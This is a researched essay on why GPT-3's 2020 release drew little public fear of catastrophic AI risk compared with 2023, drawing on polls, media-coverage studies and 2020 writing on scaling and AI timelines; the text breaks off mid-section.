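# Why GPT-3's release in 2020 did not set off a surge of concern about AI risk

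## What was GPT-3, and why does its reception matter for explaining 2023?

GPT-3 is a large language model, a computer program that continues whatever text a person gives it. OpenAI, an American AI company, described it in a paper on 28 May 2020 and began letting outsiders use it two weeks later. It wrote news stories, poems and computer code, and readers often mistook its articles for human work. Many people who followed the release were excited, while others complained about the model's errors and biases. Hardly anyone outside a small group took it as a sign that AI might one day kill everybody. That fear became a public topic in 2023, after OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT and a stronger model, GPT-4.

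A common explanation for why concern about AI risk rose in 2023 is that people had by then used a capable chatbot themselves. GPT-3 offers a way to test this explanation, because some people outside OpenAI were already using a fluent language model in 2020, yet concern did not surge. Anyone who attributes the 2023 surge to hands-on experience therefore has to explain what was missing in 2020.

### How a language model writes

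A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026), the text is "The cat sat on the", and the model assigns 0.41 to "mat", 0.19 to "floor" and 0.11 to "sofa". The remaining 0.29 is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

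P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Because the program draws at random, the same prompt (the text that the user supplies) can lead to different continuations.

The model learns these probabilities in training. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training procedure compares them with the word that actually follows, "had", and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that "had" becomes more probable. Then it moves on to "Mary had". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If that probability was 0.41, the error is 0.89, and if it was 0.11, the error is 2.21. The right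 answer is always the next word in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can train on a large part of the public internet.

To predict text more accurately, a model has to learn facts as well as grammar. CSET gives the example of a sentence that stops just before the name of the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*. A model can give the right name a high probability only if its parameters somehow encode that fact, and by continuing the sentence it answers a question. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. It does not reliably follow instructions, so users have to write a passage that the answer they want would naturally continue.

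### What was new in GPT-3

GPT-3 was new mainly in its size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced it, reported that it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier "non-sparse" model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every prediction. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before, had 1.5 billion parameters and almost the same design. For GPT-3, OpenAI also used more training data. It trained eight versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that prediction error kept falling smoothly as computing power grew.

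GPT-3 was also new in how people could use it. Until then, developers who wanted a language model to do a particular task well normally fine-tuned it, training it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, users could instead put examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and leave the model's parameters unchanged. After the researchers showed it one ungrammatical sentence with its correction, GPT-3 corrected most of the other ungrammatical sentences they gave it. When they defined an invented word, "Gigamuru", as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a Gigamuru that an uncle had given as a present.

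The news articles show how much the examples mattered. When the researchers supplied only a plausible opening line, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and made up replies. Putting three real articles at the top of the prompt solved the problem. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, ahead of the 68.0% scored by a system that was specially trained for such questions and could look things up. On Natural Questions, another test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 29.9% with examples, below the 36.6% of a fine-tuned model. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt or merely recognised one from its training.

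OpenAI also tested whether people could tell GPT-3's writing from a journalist's. For each model tested, about 80 Americans read articles of around 200 words and judged whether a human or a machine had written them. They were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time about GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. The GPT-3 result was also 52% for articles of about 500 words. These were short news items and nobody held a conversation with the model, but machine text could already pass for human text before ChatGPT.

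### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

| Date | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | No public access |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens its API | Approved applicants, in a private beta |
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI ends the waitlist for GPT-3 | Developers in supported countries |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The public, free of charge |
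| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers; developers through a waitlist |

An API lets developers who sign up, and their software, send text to a model and receive its output. OpenAI (2020) advertised this one as "text in, text out". ChatGPT did not run on the GPT-3 of 2020. OpenAI (2022) built it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, an improved 2022 version of GPT-3, and trained it further to hold a conversation. GPT-4 followed fifteen weeks after ChatGPT (Capelouto, 2023). According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, the new base model had learned to predict the next word, as earlier GPT models had. The underlying principle was thus public knowledge for the whole period, and nearly two and a half years passed between the opening of the API and the release of ChatGPT.

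### Which fear needs explaining

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It is easy to confuse with worries about bias, misinformation or jobs, and GPT-3 raised several of those, first among its makers. Brown and colleagues listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes and fraudulent student essays among its possible misuses. When they gave the model openings such as "The detective was a", a male word was the more likely continuation for 83% of 388 occupations. They also found "violent" and "terrorism" more often near mentions of Islam than near mentions of other religions, and they discussed the electricity that training consumes. When OpenAI opened the API, it promised to cut off anyone who used it for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns).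 These harms are serious, but none threatens humanity's survival.

By 2023 the list of concerns was longer. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test it adversarially, including specialists in biological risk and in AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. In May 2023, Gizmodo reported that more than 350 people in technology had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Conversation's *ChatGPT turns 1* describes such fears as far-fetched, but an explanation of why they spread should hold whether or not they were justified.

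A rise in general worry about AI is weak evidence of a rise in fear of catastrophe, because someone who tells a pollster that AI worries her may be thinking of her job. Financial Advisor's *The Year ChatGPT Changed Almost Everything*, a retrospective on ChatGPT's first year, groups misinformation, bias, lost jobs, cheating at school and the extinction statement together as "AI anxiety". When GPT-3 was released, people raised other concerns about it but said little about catastrophe.

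### Three versions of the hands-on-experience explanation

The same retrospective, which also appeared in The Star as *The year ChatGPT changed almost everything* (2023), opens with an anecdote from Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher. In 2022, people at business conferences would ask her what artificial intelligence was. A year later they were worried that it would "take over the world", and she attributed the change to ChatGPT. This is one person's account of one kind of audience. It also leaves unclear how ChatGPT caused the change, which could have happened in at least three ways.

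According to the personal version, using a chatbot changes the user's own belief. Someone types in a problem from her own work, gets a good answer, and revises her idea of what machines can do and how soon they will do more. If so, the people who used GPT-3 in 2020 should have become more worried, and people without access should not. A national poll could hardly have detected that change. OpenAI (2021) put the number of developers on its platform at "tens of thousands" by November 2021. Even 90,000 of them, all American, would have been about one adult in 2,900, and a poll of 1,000 people would probably have included none. People who used GPT-3 through another company's product would add to the number. So the general public's calm in 2020 is no evidence against the personal version, which has to be tested among the users.

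On the mass-use version, public concern depends on how many people use a product at once. When millions take up the same product within months, newspapers cover it, families talk about it, politicians get questions about it, and even people who have never used it form an opinion. Financial Advisor reported that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users a year after its release. GPT-3 never had nearly that many, so this version predicts no surge in public concern in 2020, whatever individual users thought. That prediction is correct, but it is weak evidence for this version, because any theory that attributes the surge to something absent in 2020 makes the same prediction. This version also implies that people who had not used a chatbot should have grown worried in 2023, which is a more demanding test.

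The influential-user version requires far fewer users. It holds that prominent researchers, executives, officials and journalists tried the systems and changed what they said in public, which gave everyone else a reason to worry. A private beta could have been large enough for that, and such people were presumably more likely than most to get access. Evidence from 2020 could therefore count against this version more than the other two, since it predicts that at least some influential people who tried GPT-3 would have publicly warned of catastrophe. If none did, a defender can reply that GPT-3 was too weak or too awkward to convince them, or that it convinced them but they had reasons to keep quiet, though either reply adds a cause other than use.

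The versions are compatible. A few alarmed insiders may have found an audience in 2023 only because millions of people had just tried ChatGPT.

### What a comparison of two episodes can show

It is hard to learn what caused the surge of concern by comparing 2020 with 2023, because so much changed in between. By 2023 far more people could use the model, OpenAI had trained it to behave like an assistant, it was more capable, prominent people were issuing warnings, and the pandemic no longer dominated the news. If each of these five differences is treated as simply present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and the two years show only two of them, roughly "none" and "all". John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the classic way to find a cause by comparing two cases, requires cases that are alike in every respect but one, and these differ in at least five.

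Some inferences are still possible, depending on the type of cause. A necessary condition must be present for the effect to occur. A sufficient condition always produces the effect. Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

On Monday a baker forgets the yeast and leaves her dough in the fridge, and it stays flat. On Tuesday she adds yeast and leaves the dough somewhere warm, and it rises. Yeast is necessary for this dough to rise but not sufficient, because dough with yeast barely rises in the cold. Since the effect of yeast depends on warmth, there is no single answer to how much of the rise is due to yeast. From those two days alone, though, the baker could conclude only that flour and water, which she used both times, are not enough.

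GPT-3's release in 2020 was not followed by a surge of concern about AI risk, which shows that publishing a fluent language model was not sufficient for one, and neither was hands-on use by a small group. GPT-3's reception cannot show that any factor was unnecessary, because that would require a surge without that factor. In particular, it cannot show that use was unnecessary in 2023. Use was rare in 2020 and public concern was low, which is what one would expect if use were necessary.

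Social causes rarely guarantee their effects, so it is safer to read "sufficient" here as "enough to make a surge likely". The two episodes are also connected. By 2023 informed people knew about GPT-3, and anyone who compared it with ChatGPT or GPT-4 could see how fast the models were improving, which is hard to see from one release.

Comparing people within a single year avoids part of the difficulty. In the summer of 2020, people with and without access to GPT-3 lived through the same pandemic and could read the same newspapers, so the news alone would not explain a difference in how worried they were about AI. Prior interest in AI might, though, because people had to ask OpenAI for access, and many who asked presumably already had opinions about AI.

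## How did the public reaction in 2020 compare with that in 2023?

GPT-3 became a popular topic in July 2020, about seven weeks after OpenAI published the paper. People with access to the private beta posted samples of its writing on Twitter, and the samples spread. Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, tweeted, "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future." MIT Technology Review opened its article on the model, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, with his tweet and presented it as a fair summary of the mood on social media.

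It is less clear how many people had noticed the paper in May. Synced, a news site about AI research, wrote in *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* that GPT-3 had "gone viral once again" that summer. That implies an earlier round of attention, though perhaps only among people who already followed machine learning.

### What people saw on Twitter

Many of the demonstrations were playful. The artist Mario Klingemann gave GPT-3 the title "The importance of being on Twitter", the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It". GPT-3 wrote a story in which Londoners have lost interest in every form of social life except Twitter. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, asked for "a button that looks like a watermelon" and got the code for one. Other people built a recipe creator, a writer of comedy sketches and an all-purpose Excel function. No one in the two articles came closer to alarm than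 John Carmack, a well-known games programmer, who wrote that GPT-3's ability to "sort of write code" gave him "a slight shiver".

The posts were not a fair sample of what GPT-3 wrote. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, had the model reply to essays that philosophers had written about it. He said that some sentences were not GPT-3's first attempt and that he had posted only the two most interesting complete replies. He had no access to the API, so he used AI Dungeon, an online text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. He still found the results "quite remarkable".

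People who knew GPT-3 only from Twitter saw it mostly at its best, while the testers also saw its failures. Twitter users in July 2020 had plenty of impressive text to look at, so impressive text alone was probably not enough to make people fear AI.

### Admiration and scepticism

OpenAI made some of the strongest efforts to calm the excitement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." He called the model impressive but said that it had serious weaknesses and sometimes made "very silly mistakes". He also wrote that AI would change the world and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse". In context, he was telling people to expect less of GPT-3, though a reader could have taken that last remark as a reason to worry about later models.

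MIT Technology Review similarly praised the range of GPT-3's writing but attributed its success to "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts". It likened GPT-3 to a scrapbook of text snippets from the internet and said its blunders revealed a complete lack of common sense.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, professors at New York University, published a harsher critique in the same magazine that August. Marcus had repeatedly asked OpenAI for access without getting it, Synced reported, so a colleague who had access ran their tests. Each test gave GPT-3 a short everyday scene to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and cannot smell it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drank it and died. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model wrote fluently but had no reliable grasp of the world it wrote about.

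This kind of criticism gives people little reason to fear a catastrophe. Someone who believes a model does not understand its output may well worry that it will mislead people, but is unlikely to expect it to outwit them. Admirers and critics were mostly arguing about how clever GPT-3 was, while the small group of AI safety researchers who became alarmed were asking where the next few models would lead.

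The Guardian raised the idea of human extinction in September 2020, when it published an essay written with GPT-3 under a headline that included the question "Are you scared yet, human?" The newspaper chose the subject. It told GPT-3 to argue that people have nothing to fear from AI, and supplied opening lines that mentioned Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Editors then assembled the essay from eight versions. The Guardian evidently expected readers to recognise the idea of a murderous AI, and used it to present the essay as a curiosity.

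### The worries people voiced

The objections that drew replies from OpenAI were about what GPT-3 wrote. Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, attacked a tweet generator that a developer had built on GPT-3 for producing harmfully biased sentences, and suggested that OpenAI had opened the API too early. Altman answered that OpenAI shared his "concern about bias and safety in language models" and reviewed applications before they went live. He added that OpenAI did not yet have a service "for billions of users" and wanted to learn from experience before it did. In this exchange, "safety" meant protecting people from offensive or harmful text.

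| Worry | Who raised it about GPT-3 in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Biased or hateful text | Brown and colleagues, Pesenti, MIT Technology Review |
| Misinformation | Brown and colleagues, MIT Technology Review |
| Cheating at school | Brown and colleagues, MIT Technology Review |
| Lost jobs | Nobody in the Synced or MIT Technology Review articles |
| Catastrophe | The Guardian, as the set theme of its essay |

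These few articles show what a reader of the technology press would have read that summer, but they cannot establish that nobody outside AI safety feared for humanity or for their jobs.

The concerns that the GPT-3 paper raised in 2020 persisted after ChatGPT arrived, and by 2023 they had become widespread among the public. When Monmouth University (2023) polled American adults in January 2023 about AI programs "such as ChatGPT", 65% thought it very likely that students would use them to cheat, and 78% said it would be a bad thing if AI wrote news articles.

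### General concern about AI

The best-known measure of the change in public opinion comes from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. TechSpot (2026) reports that Pew first asked this in 2021, so the series has no figure for 2020. The results below come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

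| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July to 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12 to 18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9 to 15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22 to 28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 14-point rise in 2023 is far too large to be sampling error. Pew surveyed 11,201 adults that summer, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of only 1.8 points for a smaller survey of 3,488 adults. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was already available, concern was only one point higher than in 2021. Whatever caused the rise had most of its effect between then and August 2023, a period in which chatbot use spread, OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent people issued public warnings.

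Hearing more about AI does not explain the rise by itself. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI grew by 7 points, to 33%. But people who had heard a lot were less worried than people who had heard a little, both before and after:

| How much people had heard about AI | More concerned than excited, December 2022 | August 2023 |
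|---|---|---|
| A lot | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 39% | 58% |

If 7% of adults had moved from "a little" to "a lot" and adopted the opinions typical of their new group in December, overall concern would have fallen by about half a percentage point (0.07 × 8). Instead, concern rose steeply in both groups, so either the content of what people heard had changed or something other than the amount of news was worrying them. The pattern by age is also hard to explain simply. Adults over 65 were the most worried, with 61% more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those under 30.

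A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. Stevens Institute of Technology and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed Americans in 2021 and 2023. Stevens's *TechPulse Report* (2023) shows that the share with a positive view of AI fell from 48% to 38%, although people's knowledge of AI and how often they thought they dealt with it had not changed. This counts against the idea that contact with AI drove the change in attitudes. But people's own estimates of how often they deal with AI are rough, because they may include spam filters and film recommendations as well as chatbots.

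None of these polls measures fear of catastrophe. Some of the concern is about privacy. In August 2023, 53% of Americans told Pew that AI did more to hurt than help people keep their personal information private.

Since 2023 the Pew figure has barely moved, even though many more people use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults used them by February 2026, "up substantially" from the summer of 2024. If using a chatbot reliably made people more worried, overall concern should have kept rising, unless something else was reassuring people at the same time. Regular users are also less pessimistic than Americans overall. In a June 2025 survey of Americans by the polling company YouGov (2025), 51% of those who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, while 47% of all respondents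 expected a negative effect. This does not prove that use reassures anyone, because people who like AI are more likely to use it.

Some kinds of worry have grown since 2023, although Pew's figures have stayed level. In the same YouGov series, the share of Americans who expected AI's effect on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use of AI was growing while opinions of it worsened, and that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

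### Fear of extinction

The most useful evidence on fear of human extinction from AI comes from two pollsters who asked about it before and after ChatGPT's release. Monmouth asked Americans how worried they were that machines with AI could "eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list that included "robots/artificial intelligence", and also which dangers the government should have contingency plans for. The 2022 figures below come from YouGov's analysis of how the pandemic had affected such views and from its later comparison, YouGov (2023).

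| Question | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Americans very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence (Monmouth University) | 44% (April 2015) | 55% (January 2023) |
| Britons who name AI as a likely cause of extinction (YouGov) | 5% (2016), 7% (February 2022) | 17% (mid-2023) |
| Britons who want contingency plans for AI (YouGov, YouGov) | 27% (2016), 43% (early 2022) | 64% (mid-2023) |

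The American rise of 11 points is probably real. Monmouth's 2023 poll of 805 people had a margin of error of 5.7 points. If its 2015 poll of 1,005 people had a similar design, chance could account for a difference of up to about 8 points. Most of the rise came from people who were "very worried", whose share went from 16% to 25%.

Monmouth finished interviewing on 30 January 2023, before OpenAI announced GPT-4 and about four months before the one-sentence statement on extinction, so neither event can have caused the result. But nearly eight years separate the two polls, and the worry could have grown at any point in between. The worry was also about equally common among people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI and those who had heard little or nothing.

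Opinions about AI's everyday effects hardly changed over the same period. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share who thought machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. Fear of extinction can evidently grow while general opinion stays the same, which is another reason not to infer one from the other.

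In April 2019, a year before GPT-3, the pollster Scott Rasmussen and the research firm HarrisX asked 1,004 registered voters about AI, and 57% considered it a threat to the human race, according to Palmer (2019) in the Daily Mail. That is higher than Monmouth's figure for 2023, but the two are not comparable, since one covers registered voters and the other all adults, and it is easier to call something a threat than to be worried about it. Still, this one newspaper report suggests that many Americans were ready to agree that AI was a threat before any fluent chatbot existed. They may have had no reason to think about it unless a pollster asked.

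The British question is harder to agree with because respondents can choose only three dangers from a list that also includes nuclear war and climate change. It was also asked in 2022, which makes it the best available evidence about the years around GPT-3. The share who chose AI grew by only 2 points in more than five years, then by 10 points in about 15 months, when no other cause on the list gained support.

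Even so, AI remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). Britons were also no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. The dangers people thought of had changed, perhaps more than how frightened they were. When YouGov asked what first came to mind about AI, 17% of Britons mentioned its apocalyptic potential and 52% mentioned its everyday implications, such as its effect on jobs and society.

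Support for contingency plans had already risen by 16 points between 2016 and early 2022, the largest change for any danger on the list. It then rose by about 20 points in the next 15 months, so the pace increased from roughly 3 points a year to 16. GPT-3 appeared during the slower period and may have contributed to the earlier rise, but so may the pandemic, since support for plans against pandemics and climate change also rose.

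Public concern appears to have jumped by 2023 and stayed roughly level since. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That November the figure was 43% of 1,989 adults, according to YouGov (2023). It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% again in June 2025. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included a question like the British one, and 16% of Americans named AI among the most likely causes of extinction, close to the British figure of two years before.

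People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may still not treat it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, put other issues first.

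### What newspapers and news sites published

News coverage is a useful check on the polls because researchers can still count articles from 2020, but can't go back and survey people that year. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted articles with AI as a main subject in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. The number rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019 and then fell, with some fluctuation, before surging in 2023. This is the only available news count that includes 2020, and it shows no lasting boom after GPT-3. The total could hide a modest increase in articles about language models, since it also includes articles about other AI subjects, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars.

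The three researchers then had graduate students code 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT, for the benefits and harms they mentioned. By then GPT-3 had been available to some outsiders for at least a year. This is how often the main harms came up:

| Harm or problem | Share of the 208 articles |
|---|---|
| AI's shortcomings | 53% |
| Power, regulation and oversight | 27% |
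| Bias and inequality | 25% |
| Surveillance and privacy | 20% |
| Crime, war and security | 10% |
| Fake news and deepfakes | 9% |
| Unforeseen or runaway risks | 9% |

Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only "a few" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The runaway-risk category comes closest to catastrophe, but it also includes other kinds of unforeseen danger. A Washington Post columnist wondered whether "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", but such passages were rare. Words such as "superintelligence" hardly occurred, and writers who used them were usually complaining about hype. More articles expressed disappointment with AI than wild enthusiasm for it. Vicsek and colleagues studied only elite newspapers, so their result may not hold for television or tabloids. Within those limits, it agrees with the reviews of GPT-3, which also focused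 on what the technology could not do.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), is the largest of these studies on the change after ChatGPT. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, covering the six months before and the six months after the launch. They report tenfold growth in attention in their abstract, but their monthly averages rose a little over sixfold, from 132 articles to 842. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller.

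To measure how often the articles treated AI as dangerous, Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels the type of situation a sentence describes, such as "warning" or "being at risk". They picked out the labels connected with danger, deception, weapons and crime. The share of articles with at least one such label went from 37.7% to 44.8%. Combined with the monthly averages, that is about 50 articles a month before the launch and 377 after it, an increase of 7.6 times:

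(842 × 0.448) / (132 × 0.377) ≈ 6.4 × 1.2 ≈ 7.6

The number of articles grew by a factor of 6.4, while the share that mentioned danger grew by a factor of 1.2. Readers saw far more warnings about AI in 2023 mainly because they saw far more articles about it.

The danger labels cover much more than catastrophe. For example, the researchers count the question of why artists are warning against AI-generated images as a "warning". To understand the labeled sentences better, two people each coded 400 of them, half from before the launch and half from after. One coder judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the growth came from specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats, where a writer mentions "AI risks" without naming any, also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's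 count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. This category may include fear of extinction, but the study does not count that separately.

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) tried to measure "AI anxiety" in 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers, one national and one regional in each of five Western countries, over the same twelve months. The number of headlines rose from 273 in the first half of that period to 1,409 in the second. Their anxiety index rose by 10.59% overall, but it rose by 61.41% in the regional papers and fell by 6.82% in the national ones.

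The index mostly measures the style of headlines. Its nine features include whether AI is the subject of the sentence, whether the verb normally describes a person, and whether there are questions or words about the future. "Will AI choose your next holiday?" would score on several of these without mentioning any danger. One feature records negative topics, including AI escaping human control, but it also covers discrimination and disinformation. The index is therefore not evidence that the national papers, where it fell, had become calmer about extinction or that the regional papers, where it rose, were panicking. A separate analysis of emotional tone in the same headlines found more positive than negative ones both before and after the launch, although the negative share grew.

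### How muted was 2020?

GPT-3 was a sensation in the technology press and on Twitter, but fear of catastrophe was almost absent there. In the three American newspapers, even interest in AI as a whole was lower after 2019 than in that year. The clearest evidence about the public comes from the British question about likely causes of extinction, where AI gained 2 points between 2016 and February 2022. GPT-3 probably had little lasting effect on that answer, unless something else was lowering the figure at the same time.

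None of these polls would have detected a short-lived scare in the summer of 2020. Monmouth has no data between 2015 and 2023, and YouGov's British comparison has none between 2016 and 2022. Our World in Data, a site that compiles long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI are rare, and the YouGov series it follows on fear of automation at work begins in January 2021. Two of the news studies start in mid-2022, and the one that reaches back to 2020 counts all articles about AI in that year without sorting them by type of risk. A monthly count of articles that mention AI together with human extinction, running from 2019 to 2023, would be a much better test of how quiet 2020 was.

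## Who did become more worried in 2020, and what persuaded them?

GPT-3 did alarm some people in 2020. Most of those who wrote about it already followed AI research closely, and they published on personal blogs or on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many members had long taken catastrophic AI risk seriously. They worried less about GPT-3 itself than about how much better it was than GPT-2 and what that implied about future models.

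### Why a bigger model was alarming

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the fullest case for alarm in *The scaling hypothesis* (2020). He dated the essay 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but has revised it since, so some passages are later than May. He also covered the subject in his newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), which had just outgrown a mailing service's limit of 5,000 subscribers.

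The scaling hypothesis holds that intelligence comes from simple artificial neurons and learning methods applied on a large enough scale. If it is true, developers can make AI more capable by building larger networks and training them on more data, without any new idea. The main evidence was a formula that OpenAI had fitted to its models' prediction error:

error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the amount of computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (a quadrillion operations a second for a day). Each tenfold increase in C cuts the error by about 10%. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives an error of 1.73, and a model trained with a thousand times as much computation would have an error of 1.24. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from about 18% to 29%.

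Many researchers had expected the gains from larger models to run out. Branwen himself had thought that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and was still on the scaling curve. He wrote that it had halved GPT-2's error, but this seems to be a mistake, because he used base-2 logarithms for GPT-2 and natural logarithms for GPT-3. With natural logarithms for both, the error fell by about a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73, though the comparison is rough because the two models were tested on different text. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because the further drop he projected, to 1.24, is 28%, at least as large as the one that had just surprised so many people.

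Branwen then had to explain why better prediction should lead to anything like intelligence. A model learns spelling and common phrases early, because they come up constantly. The errors that remain are rarer and harder to fix. In one of his examples, a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that picks the pronoun at random scores less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets it right, but any reader notices the mistake. Other examples include forgetting that a character has died, or predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that a model could reach it only by understanding what it read.

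Branwen admitted that this argument had never convinced him before, because the approach might have required more text than exists or impossibly large computers. GPT-3 made it look practical. Still, the formula predicts error, but not which abilities will appear at a given level of error. Branwen said he didn't know what a much larger model would be able to do, and as far as he could tell, neither did anyone else. A sceptic could reasonably draw no further conclusion from this, but it concerned Branwen because GPT-3 had learned to pick up tasks from a few examples although nobody had designed it to.

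GPT-3 was also cheap and crude. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen called it "scary because it’s a magnificently obsolete architecture from early 2018", trained on a jumble of web pages. Researchers already knew many ways to improve it, and governments and large companies could easily afford to do so. He criticized experts for telling the public not to worry when they had not predicted GPT-3 and could not say what achievement would change their minds. He also repeated a saying from the AI safety community, "there is no fire alarm", meaning that no event will make everyone agree that human-level AI is close.

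### How soon could it happen?

In "Developmental Stages of GPTs", a LessWrong member called orthonormal suggested that AI powerful enough to transform the world might need no further breakthrough, only larger and more refined versions of GPT-3. This removed a common reason for thinking that danger was far off, which was that somebody would first have to come up with a new idea. But orthonormal thought GPT-3 at least made a "hardware overhang" less likely. In an overhang, people have long had the means to build a powerful AI without noticing, so progress could be very sudden once somebody notices.

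Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, wrote in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) that he thought companies could already build systems far more powerful than GPT-3. Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt Google, Facebook and others to start projects 100 times larger within months.

His argument was mostly about money. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* he put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so a $1 billion model would take about 1% of that. He then looked for other obstacles:

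| Possible obstacle | Jones's estimate |
|---|---|
| Training text | A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's computing power would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books contain more words than that |
| Chips | GPT-3 needed about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several projects 100 times larger could exhaust the supply |
| Running costs | Even a model 1,000 times larger would cost about $2 a page |
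| The scaling trend | Researchers expected it to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days |

The last and most serious obstacle was that the research behind the scaling formula also implied that the trend would fail at less than three times GPT-3's computing power, far short of the hundredfold growth Jones predicted. He suggested that the limit might come from the short texts used in the experiments, but said he might be misunderstanding it. A break in the trend would not necessarily have stopped progress, but Jones's forecast beyond that point depended on a guess.

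Branwen expected other companies to move slowly, because he thought their researchers did not believe in scaling. By late October 2020, he noted, nobody had matched even the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model older than GPT-3. About nine months after posting *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones conceded in the comments that the post now seemed "pretty 'shrill'" and that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He still believed that companies could afford much larger models, but persuading them to pay had proved much harder than he expected.

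### A forecast that moved

Few of those who revised their AI timelines gave exact numbers. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher with an interest in robotics, did so in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). He predicted when AI would match or exceed humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work.

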